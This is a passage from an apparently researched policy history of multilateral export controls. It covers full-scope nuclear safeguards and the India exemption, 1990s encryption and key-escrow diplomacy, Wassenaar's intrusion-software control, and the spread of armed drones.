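The Carter administration, which had to carry out the 1978 Act, also contributed to the delay. According to Stewart, it cared most about stopping reprocessing and launched a long international study of the nuclear fuel cycle to build support for this goal. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, said in 1977 that there was opposition to another suppliers' meeting before the study ended, and later described the study to Stewart as a way of putting off the safeguards question. France then opposed further meetings, saying that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging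 up on them. The GAO found that American officials had no specific programme for spreading the Act's export policies and had not tried to reconvene the group. They asked the 1980 NPT review conference to endorse full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, without success.

Britain had no forum in which to negotiate international controls on inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. Some high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but the trigger list did not cover them. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. In October 1978 a British trade official accepted a control despite doubting that it would work, and thought it essential to persuade other potential suppliers to follow. British diplomats approached five countries known to make inverters and six more that might. They approached each country separately, partly because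 France preferred informal contacts and partly because they feared that Moscow would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer. Some governments agreed to controls on such dual-use goods, but slowly and unevenly, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

### Why the suppliers agreed

By the end of the 1980s the condition cost suppliers much less. According to Krause, orders for new power plants fell after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and German companies turned to servicing and modernising old ones. German companies had also embarrassed their government. One had supplied a chemical weapons factory in Libya, and many had contributed to Iraq's weapons programmes. These cases led Germany to tighten its controls in 1989 and again in 1992. Before the 1990 NPT review conference, a West German official told Britain that his government would probably announce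 the condition there, and expected it to have little effect because German safeguards requirements were already high. *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), another Nonproarchive summary, records the conversation.

France's reversal mattered most because its refusal had blocked agreement in the 1970s. By May 1991 it was ready to adopt the condition. Its main worry was what to do about a renewable contract to supply fuel to India and an agreement in principle with Pakistan. *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023) also records concern about France's isolation within the European Community, which was moving towards a common foreign policy. France decided to join the NPT in 1991 as well. Stewart explains that staying out made less sense after the Cold War and would have damaged France's credibility on disarmament.

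Britain announced its own decision on September 24, 1991. Since 1976 it had asked for safeguards only on what it exported. Under the new policy, according to Hansard (1992), it would allow no significant new nuclear supplies to any country with an unsafeguarded nuclear installation, except the nuclear-weapon states.

The Gulf War of 1991 exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that had used large amounts of equipment from the group's own members. Histories of the group usually say Iraq played a large part in its revival, and the war seems to have made governments more willing to meet and to accept restrictions of any kind. But the condition would not have stopped any sale to Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and already had full-scope safeguards. Iraq had hidden facilities from inspectors and bought equipment that was not on the trigger list. The group responded directly with a separate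 set of controls on about 65 dual-use items. The war also cannot explain the decisions of Japan and Germany, which came earlier.

In October 1991 Germany, with Australian support, proposed writing the condition into the group's guidelines. During the drafting it came to prefer a separate statement because it feared that a formal change would deter new suppliers, according to *Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023). The 27 members adopted the statement in Warsaw on April 3, 1992. According to the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an IAEA agreement covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. Members may make exceptions for the safety of existing plants, and the policy does not apply to existing contracts. The members added the condition to the guidelines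 in 1993, and the parties to the NPT endorsed it in 1995.

### How much the American law contributed

The timing is evidence against coercion as the reason European governments adopted full-scope safeguards. The United States pressed them hardest in 1978, when it cut off their nuclear supplies, and they refused to give way. They adopted the safeguards 12 or 13 years later, without any similar threat. In October 1991 Germany, which had resented the 1978 Act, proposed adding the condition to the group's guidelines.

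Krause gives the Act more credit for curbing exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Act made such exports almost impossible for foreign companies that used American technology, licences or fuel, and the German government never again encouraged such sales outside the Western world. American leverage therefore seems to have worked on the most dangerous exports, where companies depended on American inputs, but ordinary reactor sales to countries such as Argentina continued.

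The text also came mostly from the NPT rather than from the Act. The Act's phrase about activities in a state, under its jurisdiction or under its control follows the treaty almost word for word, and the Warsaw statement uses the treaty's language too. Most governments already accepted the principle for their own territory or, if they had nuclear weapons, expected other states to accept it, but they disagreed about whether to lose business over it.

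The Act probably made the 1992 agreement easier by holding the United States to the condition through 14 years of competition. Other suppliers could adopt it knowing that American companies would not take the orders they refused. After the Warsaw meeting, British officials noted that most members already had some form of the condition, but that the terms varied and implementation had been patchy. This suggests that the group mostly turned existing national rules into a common standard, after several governments had changed their minds for their own reasons.

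### The exemption for India

The condition effectively ended nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel, although Russia agreed in 1994 to supply India with a power plant and enriched uranium, which drew complaints that Russia was breaking its commitment. The George W. Bush administration later wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, but American law first required a change in the group's rules. On September 6, 2008, the group, which by then had 45 members, agreed by consensus to exempt India (Squassoni 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*).

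India had not joined the NPT and kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. In return for the exemption, it reaffirmed its commitment to non-proliferation and disarmament. The decision incorporated that statement but did not directly mention future nuclear tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). Members had to tell each other about their transfers to India.

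WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. But other suppliers also wanted Indian business. Varadarajan (2008), reporting from Vienna, wrote that India's growing economy and energy needs attracted commercial interests. Congress had accepted some loss of sales for the sake of the condition in 1978, but by 2008 the United States was leading the effort to relax it for India, a large customer and strategic partner.

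The exemption left the rule in place but weakened the reason for it. A country could now build nuclear weapons outside the treaty and still buy reactors if it was important enough to the suppliers. Pakistan has no such exemption, but China has built reactors there, saying that an agreement it made before joining the group in 2004 covers them.

Some members have been slow to use the exemption. Australia, which adopted the condition a year before the United States, agreed to sell uranium to India only in July 2026 (Dutta, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, 2026). The group has also tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. Indian officials insisted in 2011 that this general decision could not override India's exemption (DNA, *Nuclear Suppliers Group can't undo waiver granted to India*, 2011).

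In 2026 full-scope safeguards remain the Nuclear Suppliers Group's standard supply condition for every non-nuclear-weapon state except India. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reported in August that India is planning to open its nuclear industry to foreign investors and technology. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members and decides by consensus, has not admitted it.

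## Encryption and intrusion software

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and asked its allies to do the same. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Earlier American campaigns had covered rockets and reactors, which few countries could make and few buyers needed. But banks and software companies everywhere needed encryption, and anyone with an internet connection could send encryption software abroad.

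### Key lengths

An encryption key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. Someone who lacks the key can try every possible string until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of strings. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work.

According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the US Munitions List included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits until late 1996, and the State Department licensed their export under the same law as weapons. Americans could use these products at home, but Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study based on interviews with people involved in the policy, that manufacturers often made a single product weak enough to export and sold it in both markets.

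The most common 56-bit method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how weak DES had become with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and could test about 90 billion keys a second. It found the right key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of them. The table shows how long the machine would have needed to try every key, assuming the same speed for other methods.

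| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

A government with a far larger budget than EFF's could presumably read any message encrypted with a 56-bit key, but it could not try every possible 128-bit key. The argument over key length was therefore about whether intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages.

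### Spare keys for the state

The FBI wanted people to have good encryption that the police could still unlock. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, under which manufacturers would put a government-designed chip, known as Clipper, into telephones and later computers. Federal agencies would keep copies of the keys and release them to the police under a court order. Software companies and civil liberties groups opposed the plan. In July 1996 the White House proposed letting private companies hold the keys instead, and renamed the scheme key recovery.

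That October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing products with key recovery. Each licence ran for six months, and a company that made no progress could lose it. After the two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop exportable key-recovery products, and its membership later passed fifty. It is unclear how many of them were sincerely committed to key recovery. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA and had joined the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* a year later that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

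In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. His order, quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) report *Encryption*, also suspended the foreign availability provisions of American export law for encryption. Companies could use those provisions to argue against a control. Clinton's stated reason was that the government could not debate the matter in public or in court without revealing classified information.

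In fiscal year 1998 the bureau approved 1,575 of 1,753 licence applications for encryption and denied only 13. These numbers are a poor measure of lost business, since some customers probably never waited for a licence.

### Selling key recovery to allies

Clinton appointed David Aaron as his special envoy on encryption. Aaron was the American ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties' *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996) reproduces his instructions. He was to persuade other governments to accept the principle that public safety requires timely access to encrypted material, including across borders, and to endorse the cryptography guidelines that the OECD was drafting.

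*Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, a set of American talking points, explains how the plan was meant to work. Washington wanted key recovery to become the dominant technology in the commercial market. It could not require this by law, even at home, so it relied on market forces. Export rules would push American companies, which led the world market, towards key recovery. Other governments would declare their commitment to access, so that companies would expect customers for key recovery products. The talking points described the OECD guidelines as very important for winning over countries such as Japan.

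The plan needed allies' active help because foreign companies could undercut it by selling strong encryption without key recovery. The OECD's members did not give that help. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, adopted in March 1997, allowed national policies to provide for lawful access but took no position on whether governments "should, or should not, initiate legislation" to that end. Its other principles favoured market-driven development and users' freedom to choose their encryption.

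France supported the American proposals in the OECD, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. Britain supported them at first but drew back after a Labour government took office in 1997. In October of that year the European Commission rejected key escrow, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

The Bureau of Export Administration gave a more favorable account. It correctly reported that the guidelines allowed for a global key management infrastructure, and said Aaron had found that most nations had concerns similar to America's. Many governments probably did worry about criminals using encryption, but they did not conclude that a U.S.-designed system was the solution.

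### The Wassenaar decision of 1998

In September 1998 Gore dropped the requirement that American companies submit key-recovery plans to export 56-bit encryption products. Three months later the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement met in Vienna and rewrote their controls on encryption.

Until then the Wassenaar list had covered encryption of any key length but exempted mass-market software, which anyone can buy in a shop. In Vienna the members lifted controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also ended the general exemption for mass-market software and began to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. Software in the public domain, including free encryption programs, stayed exempt.

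Governments described this decision very differently. The American statement, reprinted in the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), presented it as the success of a two-year American effort that had closed a significant loophole and gone some way towards levelling the playing field for exporters. Five days later the German economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed export controls and, according to the translation by Kuner (1998) in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products. Canada's *Notice to Exporters* also described the changes as significant relaxations. The bodies that oversee internet standards, by contrast, deplored the new limit on encryption software in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998).

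These descriptions all fit the text, which loosened the rules for weak encryption and tightened them for strong mass-market software. The United States got its rule for mass-market products into a multilateral list, but without key recovery, the subject of Aaron's mission. The German ministry also mentioned that the 64-bit limit would expire after two years. Renewing it required the members' general agreement, so a single government could end the limit by withholding its agreement.

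Two large members, France and Germany, soon moved the other way. France had some of the strictest rules in western Europe on domestic use of encryption. In January 1999 its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that people could freely use keys of up to 128 bits, and promised a law to remove all remaining limits on use. In June 1999 the German cabinet declared that it would not restrict domestic use of encryption and would support the country's encryption industry. Both countries kept export controls, but neither government now seemed likely to fight for a limit on ordinary products.

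### Foreign products and American courts

American companies had long complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University and a security company found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries 18 months earlier (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. The survey identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products. Britain made the most products, 139, followed by Germany with 104.

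An industry lobby, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, which counted products but did not measure sales. The Bureau of Export Administration argued that American encryption was generally better and that American companies still dominated the market. Hoffman and colleagues judged the quality of American and foreign products comparable on average. Quality may have mattered less than either side supposed, since the bureau admitted that few if any customers checked it before buying. Customers looked at price, features and advertised strength, and they could easily compare a 40-bit label with a 128-bit one.

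A committee that advised the president on encryption exports described the case of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Microsoft's or Netscape's browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, though it had barely existed four years earlier. Encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue, so the export rules had cost American companies business in products that merely contained encryption.

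The controls also faced a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. He tried for years to get permission to export the code, then sued the State Department in 1995 with EFF's support. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the human-written text of a program, is speech, and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained its publication. After Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department, Patel ruled against the new regulations too, but the government kept them in force while it appealed. An appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999, then agreed to rehear the case.

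Other judges disagreed with her. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a floppy disk of source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. More than 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas, but the State Department classified the disk as a defence article. A judge in Washington dismissed Karn's case in March 1996, calling the matter a political question. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because teaching his own encryption program to foreign students could count as an export. He lost at trial, but an appeals court held in April 2000 that the constitution protects source code.

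In September 1999 the Clinton administration gave way and announced that it would simplify encryption exports. The new regulations appeared on January 14, 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), they replaced the key-length limits with a requirement that companies submit a product for review before selling it and report on exports afterwards. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and certain countries. In December 2000 the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products, and the bureau later changed its own rules to match.

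The weak encryption of the 1990s stayed in use much longer than the rules that had required it. In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, in how web browsers and servers set up secure connections. Many servers still supported "export-grade" modes, which programmers had added to satisfy the old American limits. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and server into using one of these modes, then break the weak key. The flaws affected Americans as well as the foreigners the limits had targeted.

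### Why the encryption rules did not last

The usual lesson is that governments cannot control software. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) attribute this to the almost zero cost of copying, and they see the same problem in open-weight AI models. The best example is Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that Philip Zimmermann wrote and released in the United States. It spread around the world despite the export rules. US Customs investigated for three years, and in 1996 prosecutors announced they would bring no charges.

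But officials at the time were not very worried about PGP. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that it was background noise. It was hard to use, and few people used it. From 1992 to 1994, Stewart Baker was the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He recalled that the agency would gladly have settled for control over companies making more than $10 million a year, because it expected to find exploitable mistakes in everyone else's programs.

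Companies as large as Microsoft generally obey export law. For much of the 1990s they shipped weak encryption abroad, as the NSA wanted, so the controls worked fairly well on the products that mattered most to the agency. Determined criminals could always get something stronger because software can be copied, but that doesn't explain why the government stopped restricting Microsoft.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry pressure was the main reason the administration gave up key escrow. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreigners would not buy products to which the US government held a key. McConnell called industry the strongest voice in the decision. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product that the government knew something about.

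Only 11 of the 55 people the researchers approached agreed to an interview, and the interviews took place more than twenty years after the events. One interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, credited the courts and public opposition instead. Baker said nobody had looked closely at industry's claim about foreign customers, so an untested claim may have settled the matter. The study also stops at key escrow. The courts and the allies may have mattered more by 1999, when Washington abandoned the key-length limits after losing in an appeals court and after France and Germany had both declared support for the free use of encryption.

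Lobbying in Washington does not explain why allied governments resisted. The Vienna meeting offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments accepted a limit on the key length of mass-market software but refused to favour products with key recovery. Ease of copying cannot explain the difference, since both rules covered software that anyone could copy. The governments probably objected to the demand for access to keys. American officials were willing to let foreign companies hold the keys, but according to the president's advisory committee, foreign governments and rival companies were already telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

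The allies did see some shared threat, since they too had criminals and terrorists to worry about. But encryption also protects banks, companies and ministries against thieves and foreign spies, so a government that limits it weakens its own security, while one that refuses to sell a reactor loses only the sale. This may be why the allies eventually agreed on full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports but not on a lasting limit for everyday encryption.

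The George Washington University survey also weakens the claim that encryption was impossible to control. Of the eight largest foreign producers, all but Israel belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Those seven governments could have refused licences for many of the products that American companies complained about, and after Vienna they had a multilateral rule to cite. Much of the foreign supply was therefore available because allied governments chose to allow it.

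### Intrusion software

European governments proposed a control on intrusion software, and the United States took years to adopt it. During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists discovered that authoritarian governments had used Western surveillance products to spy on dissidents, and campaigners pressed the British government to restrict sales. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members in 2013 to add tools for intrusion software and systems for monitoring internet traffic to the dual-use list.

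The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts data or changes how a program runs. They controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with such software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The targets were commercial packages such as FinFisher, which let police and intelligence agencies take over a suspect's computer. Just Security warned early that the wording did not clearly separate these packages from ordinary security work.

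A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real, and sends it to the program's maker. The exploit may well fit the definition of intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write it looks like technology for developing such software. If the maker is in another country, sending the warning could be an export that needs a licence.

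In May 2015 BIS published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It went further than many people expected:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions.
- The rule covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own networks.
- BIS would presume refusal for any product that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, meaning attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.
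- Applicants would have to hand over parts of their source code if BIS asked for them.

BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have on business, and asked for comments. Two large security companies, Symantec and FireEye, objected, as did independent researchers. Digital rights groups including EFF (2015) filed joint comments, and human rights groups that had wanted limits on surveillance exports joined industry in opposing the draft. BIS withdrew the draft. In January 2016 subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee and the Homeland Security Committee held a joint hearing on the Wassenaar control. In March Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, promised to seek the control's removal. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, her letter also told the industry that the United States would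 not implement the control as it stood.

The BIS draft had noted that the United States was committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar lists. The United States openly declined to control intrusion software, but it could not get the control removed from the lists. In December 2016 the other 40 members refused even to narrow its wording. The original agreement had set no expiry date for the control, so changing it required general agreement. This favoured the European governments, just as the expiry date on the 64-bit encryption limit, which could be renewed only by general agreement, had favoured that limit's opponents in 1998.

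The United States had more success with an amendment. Two outside security specialists joined the technical meetings from June 2016, according to one of them in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged while disclosing a vulnerability or responding to a cyber attack. They also excluded authorised software updates and narrowed the software control from anything that communicates with intrusion software to products made for its "command and control", but they kept the broad definition of intrusion software.

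The amended rule was much easier for the US government to accept. On October 21, 2021, BIS published an interim rule that adopted the controls, with a new exception that lets exporters send the products to most destinations without a licence. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reported that BIS made the rule final in May 2022.

The European Union had put intrusion software on its control list in 2015, so it applied the control for more than six years without the United States, the largest software-producing country. Israel, home to several surveillance companies, is not a Wassenaar member, but its law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. Hinck reports that European companies were still found selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators despite the controls, which led the EU to start rewriting its export law with more attention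 to human rights.

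## Armed drones: limits that rival sellers did not share

Armed drones, like intrusion software, raise concerns about how buyers will use them. From 2015 the United States tried to turn its own conditions for selling armed drones into an international norm. More than fifty states signed a declaration to that effect, but the main rival sellers did not, and in 2018 the United States began to loosen its own limits.

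### A missile rule for aircraft

The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds of 500 kg payload and 300 km range apply to unmanned aircraft as well as rockets. This made sense in 1987, when most drones were targets that flew one way. Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues (2017) point out in *Drone Proliferation*, a CNAS paper written for the first Trump administration, that modern drones return to base and work much more like ordinary aircraft. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, and it does not distinguish between armed and unarmed drones.

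The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that can carry missiles, exceeds both thresholds, which puts it in Category I. American officials therefore had to start from a strong presumption of refusal when an ally asked for one, but not when it asked for an F-16 fighter, which can carry far more.

The United States restricted drone exports more than the regime required. By May 2017 it had authorised armed drones only for Britain and Italy, and Italy had waited four years for an answer. In 2014 the Obama administration refused to sell Jordan the Predator XP, an unarmed model below the Category I threshold, although Jordan already flew F-16s and received more than $300 million a year in American military aid. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did get the Predator XP.

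### Who sold instead

Jordan turned to China, and in 2016 satellite images of a Jordanian air base showed a CH-4, a Chinese drone comparable to the Reaper. By 2017, according to Catalano Ewers and colleagues, ten countries had bought armed drones from China: Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and the UAE. The United States had supplied armed drones only to Britain. Israel had exported more military drones than any other country, but most were unarmed reconnaissance models.

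Later counts also put China well ahead. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of these bought from China. The United States exported them to one country in the same period. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a SIPRI figure of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries in about a decade.

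In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used data from 1994 to 2019 to study why countries acquire armed drones. They found that security threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation, and that a country's type of government also mattered. Their 2020 essay connects this to supply. American restraint left much of the market to China, and few of China's customers were democracies. Washington wanted armed drones to go to responsible users, but its limits may have increased the share held by authoritarian governments.

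Horowitz also co-wrote the CNAS paper, which recommended looser export rules, so the data and the policy advice come partly from the same person. The counts also don't show that every Chinese sale replaced an American one. Washington would hardly have sold armed drones to Myanmar or Turkmenistan under any policy. The Gulf states are better evidence that American limits sent buyers to China. *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025), a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt as the main buyers of Chinese armed drones, but only Pakistan is a major importer of Chinese arms overall. Low prices and quick delivery probably attracted the other three, but so did the lack of an American alternative.

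China has promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines and says the drones it exports fall just below Category I. But press reports and outside experts name it as an exporter of Category I drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They also name the UAE, whose government denies making or exporting such drones.

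Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, but membership did little to restrain its drone exports. The presumption of refusal does not apply to its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, because it carries only about 150 kg. The payload threshold was based on the weight of a nuclear warhead, which has little to do with drones that destroy tanks with small guided bombs. Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020.

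### Turning sales conditions into a norm

On February 17, 2015, the Obama administration announced a new drone export policy. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) kept the presumption of refusal for Category I drones and added conditions on use. Every buyer of an American military drone had to agree to "principles for proper use", which included obeying international law and not using the drone for unlawful surveillance or force against its own population. The department also promised to work with other countries on similar standards.

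Catalano Ewers and colleagues found that the United States remained reluctant to sell armed drones after 2015, so the prospect of access to the best drones gave few governments a reason to accept the principles of good conduct.

In October 2016 the State Department published a Joint Declaration on how states should export and use armed drones. The signatories "recognize" five principles:

- International law applies to armed drones, as it does to other weapons.
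- Responsible export is important, in line with existing arms control norms.
- Exports should be consistent with the existing control regimes and take into account the buyer's record of keeping its obligations.
- "Appropriate voluntary transparency measures" on exports are important.
- The signatories are "resolved to continue discussions" on how states transfer and use these drones.

The preamble adds that none of this should undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring armed drones. The declaration has no list of forbidden buyers or uses, and no procedure for complaints. Its drafters left out much of the 2015 American policy.

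| Subject | US policy, 2015 | Joint Declaration, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Buyer must agree to obey it | Signatories recognise that it applies |
| Unlawful force or surveillance at home | Buyer must agree not to use drones for it | No specific provision |
| Checks after the sale | Possible monitoring and extra security conditions | No provision |
| Operator training to reduce accidental harm | Buyer must provide it as appropriate | No provision |
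| Category I drones | Strong presumption of refusal | Exports should be consistent with existing regimes |

Rachel Stohl, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, objected that the declaration's standards were lower than American ones, which could leave American companies facing stricter rules than their competitors, according to the Stimson Center's *Rachel Stohl quoted in Defense News on U.S. declaration*. Leading states often spread their own rules partly to make competitors bear the same burden, but this declaration could not do that even if every seller signed it.

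The low standards made it easy to sign. The first published list had 45 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan. By July 2018 the total was 53, according to *Mapping* (2018), a survey by the British campaign group Article 36. But China, Israel, Russia, India, Brazil, France, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had not signed. Iraq, Jordan and Nigeria, three of China's ten customers in the 2017 count, endorsed the principles, which did not bar them from buying more Chinese drones.

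### Rules on use

The United States was the most active user of armed drones, which affected how other governments saw its proposals. In 2016 it acknowledged 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015. It put civilian deaths at between 64 and 116, while independent organisations estimated between 200 and 900. Catalano Ewers and colleagues argue that secrecy about the strikes made them look illegitimate and set a dangerous precedent for other countries.

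In 2014, Pakistan, where many drone strikes had taken place, put forward a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council calling on states to obey international law in such strikes, be transparent about them and investigate them. It passed by 27 votes to 6, with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia voting for it and the United States, Britain and France against. France, Germany and Britain said the council was the wrong place to discuss the subject.

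China and Russia may have voted that way mainly to embarrass Washington, since neither signed the 2016 declaration. But the vote shows that many governments were willing to discuss rules on drone strikes, while American diplomats preferred to discuss exports. This made the American campaign look partly like an effort to protect American freedom of action, and preserving that freedom was one of the policy aims listed in the CNAS paper.

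### Talks without a text

AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) reported that the State Department called the declaration "an important first step toward comprehensive international standards". The department planned talks on the details for the following spring, and the Netherlands offered to host a meeting. In 2017 a small group led by the United States was drafting more detailed standards. Article 36 listed Britain, the Netherlands and Germany as reported participants.

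Campaigners feared that a text written this way would be weak, and Just Security's *Global Group of Civil Society Organizations Raise Concerns* reported their objections. The UN's disarmament research institute recommended an open process under the UN that would cover the use of drones as well as their sale.

In December 2018 the British minister Alan Duncan told Parliament that the discussions were continuing and that it was "not yet clear when they will conclude" (Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2018)). The discussions never produced an agreed text. SIPRI wrote in its 2022 yearbook that no multilateral process was dedicated to regulating armed drones. In 2024 Portugal, speaking for a core group of countries, again raised the spread and use of armed drones at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

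### Loosening the limits

The Trump administration replaced the 2015 policy in April 2018. According to Horowitz and Schwartz, the new version let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments instead of through the Pentagon. It also stopped treating a drone as armed just because it carried a laser to mark targets for other weapons. The presumption of refusal for Category I drones remained.

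Removing that presumption for everyone required the agreement of the missile regime's other members, so the United States began submitting proposals to them in 2017. A version from March 2018 would have moved drones below a certain speed into Category II, where governments decide case by case. Speed was a plausible way to separate drones from cruise missiles, which usually fly faster than a Reaper. The United States revised the proposal several times to meet other members' objections, but the members did not adopt it.

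On July 24, 2020, the administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The change covered the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, but not cruise missiles or advanced combat drones. An official quoted by Airforce Technology said that the drones in question posed no risk of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The official also encouraged other members and China to review exports in the same way, four years after Washington had asked other states to endorse restraint.

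The Biden administration kept the change, and in January 2025 issued a memorandum that further loosened American practice under the regime. On September 15, 2025, the second Trump administration announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The State Department had told Congress that this would open new markets. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an unnamed American official told Reuters the aim was to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

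Reuters (2025) also reported that the change would unlock a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s and help countries such as the UAE that had struggled to buy American drones. By then, the slower drones had been free of the automatic presumption for five years. Some of the delay must therefore have come from outside the missile regime, either from other parts of American arms export policy or from the buyers themselves.

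### Sales and reactions since

Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for the MQ-9B, the newer version of General Atomics' MQ-9, at $12 billion, with several large purchases still to come. The 2025 change does not explain all of these sales, because large procurements take years and close allies could already buy the aircraft. Some limits also remain. Kuramitsu noted that the United States was not supplying large drones to Ukraine for fear that enemies would obtain the technology.

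In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible $24.3 billion sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Washington now reviews large drones in the same way as fighters, so it would find it hard to refuse the Saudis a Reaper on proliferation grounds. Jordan faced a similar inconsistency in 2014, when it flew American fighters but could not buy an unarmed American drone.

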